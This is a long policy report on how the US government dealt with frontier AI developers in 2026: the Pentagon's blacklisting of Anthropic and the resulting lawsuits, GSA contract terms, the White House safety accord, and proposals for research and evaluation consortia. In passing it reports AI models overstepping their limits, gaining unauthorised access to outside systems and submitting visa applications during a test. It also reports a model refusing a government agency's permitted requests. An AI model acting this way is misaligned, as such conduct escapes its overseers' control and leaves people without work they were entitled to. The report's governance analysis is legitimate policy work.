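Official endorsement also has some value, since companies may hope it will lead to government contracts. Under the open-research terms in Fermilab's contract, recipients need the department's approval for press releases about their projects. The department also publishes a list of partner organisations, which includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, which signed a memorandum in December 2025 and pledged support in October 2026, is missing from one undated version without explanation. A place on the list is less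 valuable than access to a laboratory, and a company with a strong reputation may not need the listing.

The department has to weigh all this against its growing dependence on the companies. If it made early safety testing a condition of membership, a developer might withdraw credits that scientists were already using. Nvidia alone promised more than 40% of the October total. The department has taken the useful precaution of requiring that the mission's products not depend on one type of computer hardware, according to insideHPC. This should make it easier to replace a supplier that refuses its terms.

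## Purchasing terms, release holds and the White House accord, 2026

The Energy Department asked frontier developers for computing credits and included no AI safety duty in its standard terms. Other parts of the US government dealt with the same companies in 2026 without a research consortium. In September the White House obtained safety promises from six of them. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was trying to make one developer drop its own limits on military use of its models.

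### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. One developer could therefore receive as much each year as SEMATECH had, before adjusting for inflation.

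According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the department more freedom than it gave its commercial customers, including for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

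These were conduct conditions, but the company had imposed them on the government. They were hard to enforce because Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

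Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that it was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI. For example, an agency that had promised to obey the law could still use a model to combine scattered, lawfully held records into a detailed account of a person's life.

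The government's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

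The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). If so, the two limits would have restricted little of the department's ordinary work. It still had a reason to object, since a company and a general might disagree about how much human supervision a drone needs. But the department's proposed wording did not address lawful uses that a model cannot perform safely.

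### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

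Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth then designated the company under two laws. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

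Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court declined to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

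On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down one designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

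On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever the company trains a new version, so the department could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse work the department considered necessary.

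The majority found no retaliation, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion and deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

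On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

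Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work done for it, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Other agencies can use Claude under Lin's ruling. Lin notes in her order that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

### The limits of purchasing power

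The department did not get the term it wanted from Anthropic, even though the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Few firms could have absorbed that loss. The threat may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors, who now know how much a refusal can cost. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so it could do without Anthropic.

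A government that wanted more safety could use the same competition between suppliers, for example by buying only from developers that submit their models for testing. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, so an agency would not need a supply-chain law to turn down an untested model.

The harsher penalty, designation, might be more difficult to use against a developer that refuses a safety test. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation because the company might stop its product from doing something the department needed. That reasoning would apply poorly to a developer that refuses a test but still supplies a working model.

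### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across government, wrote its AI terms with much less conflict. It consulted industry on drafts and issued a standard clause at the start of October, effective October 19. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulation so that it could use the clause before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

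The law firm Wiley sets out the details in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems. A contractor covered by the clause must:

- make its best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and document this;
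- pass most of the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model;
- tell the agency's contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours;
- provide guidance and technical help when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.

Suppose Larch, the invented AI developer, sells a chatbot to a federal agency. On Monday morning a subcontractor commits a serious breach of the rules on handling the agency's data. Larch has until Thursday morning to report it. If it doesn't, it has broken its contract, and the agency has a customer's ordinary remedies.

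The clause also takes some control away from developers, because it overrides any terms of service that conflict with it. An agency has good reason to want this, since companies often reserve the right to rewrite their online terms. But developers also use such terms to forbid dangerous uses. A Larch safety rule that conflicted with the clause would lose its force, though a rule on a subject the clause doesn't address should still apply.

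Companies won some changes to the clause. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that a draft might exclude open-source AI, and they disliked its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version defines several kinds of open model and does not require contractors to pass on the rules about the origin and foreign control of some open components. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

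GSA wrote the clause to safeguard government data, so the duties above are security terms. None requires Larch to test whether its model could help somebody build a weapon. GSA could add such a test in the same way, and it would apply to every developer that wanted to sell to the agencies using the clause, though developers could still avoid it by not selling to the government.

### Reports of release holds

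A purchasing condition affects only what the government buys. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described a much broader form of control, stating in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is accurate, officials had gained a say over when companies could sell their products, which no research consortium had given them.

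There is little evidence for this claim. ARI makes it in one sentence of its summary, without naming a model, company, official or law. ARI was also campaigning for a statute that would set clear rules for such decisions, so it had an interest in drawing attention to informal ones. The claim is still plausible, because officials were testing unreleased models that summer and a developer might have agreed to wait for the results.

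The legal authority for these holds is just as unclear. No federal agency had a general power to approve frontier models, and NIST mentioned no right to delay a release when it announced its testing agreements. The holds therefore most likely rested on the companies' consent. The companies may have consented reluctantly, since Hegseth had shown in February that officials were prepared to threaten a developer with exclusion or the Defense Production Act. It is unknown whether anyone made such a threat over a release.

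Informal holds can stop a dangerous release quickly, but they have serious disadvantages. If officials ask Larch to wait without giving their criteria, Larch does not know what to fix. It also cannot tell whether they would treat a competitor the same way. A judge would have no written decision to review. Officials could favour a company they liked or punish one that had criticised them.

ARI proposes that Congress create an emergency power with limits:

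1. A senior official named in the law orders a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order takes effect at once.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does so, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule, but it lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period.
4. The court upholds the order only if there is substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

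This would give officials time to act and the company a prompt hearing. ARI would apply its wider plan only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ basic calculations. These thresholds would exempt university laboratories and most start-ups.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

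Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish for its frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
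- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

Companies and banks already use similar layers to manage financial risk. The arrangement is useful because a team that has spent months building a model may be slow to admit a fault. At Larch, for example, the external auditor could tell the directors that the monitoring system had missed half of the simulated attacks, even if the engineers considered it adequate.

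The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. In this report's terms, the accord contains conduct conditions and the beginnings of a joint standard, but no safety set-aside. The external audit is not an access term, because the company opens its systems to an auditor it has hired rather than to a government body.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead,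 project optimism and police yourselves."

The government did not pay the companies to sign, but they had other reasons. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems four times. Three states had passed laws on frontier safety and Congress was considering others. Trump had said earlier in September that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely. A voluntary accord may have looked better than stricter rules, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also published their own proposals for federal legislation.

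Many of the promises may have required little change, since large developers already tested their models for some of these dangers. The external audits and board oversight probably required more change.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

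The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the charter gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and how to control AI models and hold someone accountable for them. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

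Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but did not say how they would respond.

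A developer that expects officials to use its reports against it in a contract dispute has a reason to say as little as possible. This is a particular problem for Anthropic because of Michael's double role. Developers might report more fully to a separate safety office, under a rule against using the reports in purchasing decisions.

### The deadlines of December 3

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on a schedule, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

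| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying |

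The dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a company has named an auditor or published a roadmap. It is much harder to tell whether the work is good. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the schedule does not say when the auditors must finish. For the board review, a company need only "aim" to hold a meeting.

All the commitments remain voluntary. Each company hires or appoints the auditor, internal team and board committee that do the checking. The task force can ask about progress, but companies do not have to show it the auditor's findings or publish them. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. A company that missed one might face criticism from officials who also buy its products, and one that lied about an audit might face a lawsuit from investors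 or customers.

### The case for a self-regulatory body

The companies' regular meetings could develop into a permanent organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry sets and applies rules for its own members. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

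Such a body would have some advantages. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they could revise a testing standard within weeks, while a government rule might take years. They would also benefit from sharing safety methods.

Nguyen worries most that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. He expects them to focus on a few measures, such as whether a model can improve itself or help with a cyberattack, and to neglect matters such as leaks of personal information. He recommends that a national laboratory or a similar research centre represent the government's security concerns, and that civil society groups choose an organisation to speak for the public. Hospitals, banks and others that use frontier AI would also join. These members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice.

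These changes would help outsiders find out what the companies were doing, but an AI body would still have less power over its members than FINRA has. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, whose rules the SEC reviews. FINRA can fine or expel its members. An expelled broker may lose its business, but if an AI body expelled Larch for releasing an untested model, Larch could keep selling the model.

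ARI objects to self-regulation in general because developers can revise their commitments at will. It would let them contribute to standards but have the government set the minimum and decide whether each company met it. ARI also argues that there is no healthy market of independent firms able to verify AI safety. This is a problem for the accord, since six large companies have to hire auditors by the end of December. An auditor with few other possible clients may hesitate to criticise the company paying it.

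ARI proposes that government examiners do all the checking at first. Once enough qualified private firms existed, a developer would choose one and the government would assign another, so that Larch could not rely only on the most lenient auditor it could find. This would be more reliable than the accord's arrangement, but it would need a law, money and expert staff. The government's existing testing centre, with its $10 million budget, could not take on such work without a large expansion.

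Competition law could also limit what a self-regulatory body does. Chatbot subscribers have already sued several developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A group of six companies might not qualify for the 2004 protection for standards organisations, and that protection does not cover the companies themselves in any case.

A self-regulatory body therefore seems best suited to work that benefits all its members, such as common tests and incident-reporting procedures. It would be least reliable when one company had to give up a profitable release for the public's benefit. Officials could strengthen it by buying only from members in good standing, which GSA could require through its contract clause, or by asking Congress to make membership mandatory. The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so before finishing, it could check how many of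 the six companies had kept their promises.

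## Proposals for a larger AI research consortium, 2023–2026

The White House accord relies on six companies to check their own work, using auditors they hire. Since 2023, researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements, ranging from dividing safety tests among independent evaluators to putting the most advanced American AI development under direct government control.

### A consortium for risk evaluations

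In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium of developers and independent evaluators to stop developers from picking lenient evaluators. The consortium would also advise governments. They listed only six outside organisations then testing frontier models for large-scale risks, and worried that several might study deception while another danger went unstudied.

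A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would assign the model to several accredited evaluators and set their fees, so that evaluators would not neglect a danger because studying it paid badly. For example, one evaluator might test whether a new model from Larch, a fictional developer, could help somebody grow a virus, while another tested its hacking ability. Each evaluator would then recommend approving or rejecting the model. If any evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would warn other developers, who might pause work on similar models.

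The plan combines a joint testing standard with a possible condition on conduct, the pause. Developers with a conflict of interest could join the consortium as non-voting members. Fees or government subsidies could fund it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that a government might threaten to cut its subsidy to get a decision it wanted. They see promise in CERN's model. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, richer countries pay more but each country has one vote.

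Money would be the easiest part, since large developers could pay many times the budget of the US government's testing centre. A leading company would also keep its technology from its rivals, since only the evaluators would examine its model. But it would lose some control over when it released products, and the proposal gives it little reason to accept that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the means of enforcement to later research. A large developer that stayed out could take the members' customers during a pause. As with a self-regulatory body, a purchasing condition or a law could make staying out less attractive.

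### A "SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, wants a consortium to pay for research that companies neglect. *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, his article in The Fulcrum, proposes a narrow body, funded partly by its members, that would share its results widely and close once it had done its job. It would study alternatives to large language models, develop tests of what models can do and advance the AI frontier more generally. Frazier wants the government to help companies cooperate and then withdraw, so he proposes no conditions on their conduct, and the work on tests is the closest the proposal comes to a safety provision.

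Frazier bases his case on SEMATECH and somewhat overstates its success. He writes that Intel saved $300 million in return for $17 million in total, but Intel paid roughly that much each year.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes a consortium focused on safety and security, led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It would study unexpected abilities in AI models, the protection of models and hardware from attack, and the behaviour of large numbers of AI agents. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face, and the companies would see the results early and keep full commercial rights. Agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money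 into this work.

Companies could easily afford either plan. SEMATECH's largest members paid $15 million a year. If six AI developers each paid that much and the government matched them, the consortium would have $180 million a year, 18 times the budget of the government's testing centre.

Whether a leading company would share its work depends on the subject. If Larch had found a promising alternative to language models, it would want to keep the idea to itself, just as AT&T kept its chip-making process from SEMATECH's other members. It would lose much less by sharing a test for deception. Kraprayoon also makes a better case that the market neglects the proposed research. Companies have good reason to fix faults that annoy customers but less reason to study failures that arise when many companies' agents interact, because nobody knows who would be liable.

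A company that stayed out would do limited damage to these plans. It could use the published results without paying, which might tempt others to leave, but the research could continue. Losing access to its models would do more harm, because researchers might then miss dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

### An American-led allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the assumption that more computing power will keep producing better models, until only the richest companies and governments can afford to train them. He proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the largest models together. The allies might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield describes five phases:

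1. The governments agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a secure computing centre, probably in the United States, and trains one frontier model. It assesses the risks beforehand and tests the model throughout. Users in member countries get access through a central service or through licensed organisations that hold copies.
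3. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership buys newer chips and trains a larger model. It decides whether to continue every one or two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. Other companies can buy them later.
5. The partnership negotiates with rivals such as China. They remain outside, but might receive some test results or carry out inspections.

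Belfield considers giving each country a vote but thinks the US government would probably insist on making the decisions itself. Allies and companies could object or leave. He hopes a clear lead over its rivals would give the partnership time to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

The partnership could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or even trillions. Governments have announced much less so far. Korea's frontier project, Japan's planned support for a national developer, Europe's fund for AI gigafactories and American funding for the Genesis Mission together come to less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Companies would therefore have to pay for most of the partnership. Belfield welcomes their money, partly because he expects buying the companies outright would cost trillions. But investors who provided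 most of the budget would expect a large say in how the partnership ran, including when it released a model.

A leading developer could join the pilot as a partner without giving up its own models. By the fourth phase, it would have to join or do without the newest chips. Belfield says this would not amount to a ban on private training, but it could have much the same effect. Chip makers would have to turn away some of their largest customers, which they would be unlikely to do unless a law or a very large public order made it worthwhile.

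A company that stayed out would fall behind only if progress continued to depend on the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if developers found more efficient methods or learned to train large models across many sites. The Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, could also create problems by staying out. The plan deliberately excludes China and relies on export restrictions to keep it behind. If those restrictions failed, the partnership would lose the lead meant to give it time for safety work.

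In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Their companies would give up much less by agreeing on rules than by merging their most valuable research.

### Safety rules for a single government project

Some Americans want the government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single project under its own control. AGI means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether it should.

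The main safeguard is a board of technical experts. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Staff would report to the board every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. The project would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for halting work, so the board had time to act. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

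AI systems that do AI research could make the project move faster than people can supervise it. The board would therefore set firm limits on what those systems could do without permission, and supervision would have to increase as research sped up. If AI agents made experiments four times as fast, for example, the old schedule of checks would no longer be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for using automated researchers to improve safety as well as capabilities.

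The government would have to pay for the project or force companies to supply it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the President take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model, but notes that lawyers dispute this. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, mainly as a power to put government orders ahead of other customers'.

Companies would have no obvious reason to join such a project willingly, and it could not bring in a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project's leaders to remain free to abandon the race and negotiate if they learn that they cannot build AGI safely. This may be the hardest rule to keep, because the government would probably have started the project to win. The board's veto would be stronger than any safety term in the other proposals, but it would bind a government project, so Congress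 would be setting terms for the executive branch instead of for private developers.

### Capture, speed and exclusion

Members could capture a consortium and use it to protect themselves. They would know more about their models than any official, and under several of these plans they would also provide much of the money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The proposal to deny votes to members with a conflict of interest would only partly solve this problem, because evaluators would still need the developers' cooperation and might hope for more work from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered keeping evaluators' identities secret but admitted that this might be unrealistic in such a small field. Public money guaranteed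 for several years would give evaluators more protection.

A consortium could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Frazier says he wants to advance the frontier, and even safety research can do so, since a good test of hacking skill also helps a developer train a model to hack better. Belfield argues that a partnership with a clear lead would feel less pressure to cut corners. That may be true of the partnership's members, but a rival that feared its success might hurry. He thinks including allies would make the project less threatening, because the United States could not easily plan a surprise attack without their knowledge.

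Belfield accepts that his partnership would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one. He answers that rising costs are already concentrating power in a few companies, and that Congress, the courts and allied governments could supervise the partnership. But the allies seem poorly protected if they have no vote. Belfield himself notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The Netherlands and Taiwan could make a more credible threat to leave, because the partnership would need their factories.

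Small companies might gain access to research they could not afford, but high dues could keep them out, as they did at SEMATECH. Under Belfield's plan, small companies could train smaller models of their own and build products on the partnership's models, which would make them customers of a single powerful supplier.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues want representatives from poorer countries to help govern the evaluation consortium. Belfield expects these countries to need something to trade for access to the partnership's models, but does not specify what. A consortium that only tests models can admit many countries without much risk, but if it builds them, each new member could make theft easier.

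### Why companies fear joint safety decisions

Every voluntary plan requires rival companies to cooperate, which can conflict with antitrust law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts normally condemn outright any agreement to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and apply the rule of reason to most others.

Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a challenge. Companies can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or exchange reports of accidents. They would take a greater risk if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, left business customers to one company and consumers to another, or told one another their release dates.

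An agreement to pause development is the hardest case, because it restricts output. Felstead examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They promise one another to pause when a model fails a safety test | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
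| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Uncertain, though independent tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation says so | None |

Felstead concludes that the cooperative-research statute Congress passed in 1984 and later extended would probably cover companies that design safety tests together or share technical benchmarks. But the statute guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to people making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify.

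The statute excludes marketing restrictions, so it probably would not protect a joint pause. Suppose Larch and two rivals write a test for whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The statute should cover that research. If they also agree not to release any model that fails, the statute probably does not cover that agreement, and a customer who wins a lawsuit over it could collect triple damages.

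Uncertainty about the law can discourage even lawful cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The companies were unsure how much information they could lawfully share with one another.

They had little official advice. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones", including ones for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less and for joint research with at least three independent competitors. These zones would probably not have helped the leading AI developers. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of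 Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted.

### The request for a waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's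 call to slow down*, noted that an American waiver would not resolve the companies' position in Europe.

Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes their argument that the companies agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers' evidence includes the public replies to Amodei and a July statement by senior employees of several developers, who wanted government support for a global effort to slow automated AI research. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

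The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. This may make their case harder to win, because much of what the executives said in public was a request for government action. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat merely parallel behaviour as one. Public statements of support are still riskier than silence, since a court could read them as promises to act together. Even a weak case can discourage companies from talking, because defending it takes time and money.

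Amodei's request met strong resistance in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" where he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair and a vice chair of the president's AI task force, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust relief, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and suggested another structure for safety talks.

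Earlier in the year, senators had sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies were still asking for antitrust relief in the autumn.

### Exemption, guidance or regulation

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower release of new capabilities. Most of the experts who answered in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a proposed venture.

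The experts had good reasons for caution. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh harm to competition against greater safety, and that a Supreme Court ruling may forbid them to try. If the agencies accepted safety as an excuse, companies could ask them to accept other social goals too. Only one quoted expert was open to an exemption, and that expert feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

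In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. This is probably true of joint tests and accident reports, but guidance would help less with a joint pause. Felstead warns that guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and that a new administration may change it. A favourable letter from the Justice Department, for example, would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

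Congress could provide firmer protection. Felstead discusses a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, that would let companies exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would come close to what Amodei requested, though it might not protect an agreement to delay a product. Felstead also suggests amending the cooperative-research statute to allow pauses that address a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

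Congress could protect Larch and its rivals on the condition that they accept safety terms, such as giving their test results to a government body and letting officials end a pause that was no longer necessary. Companies want this protection and cannot get it elsewhere, so it could give the government more leverage over them than a research grant would. The government would also have to ensure members did not use a pause to hold back smaller competitors.

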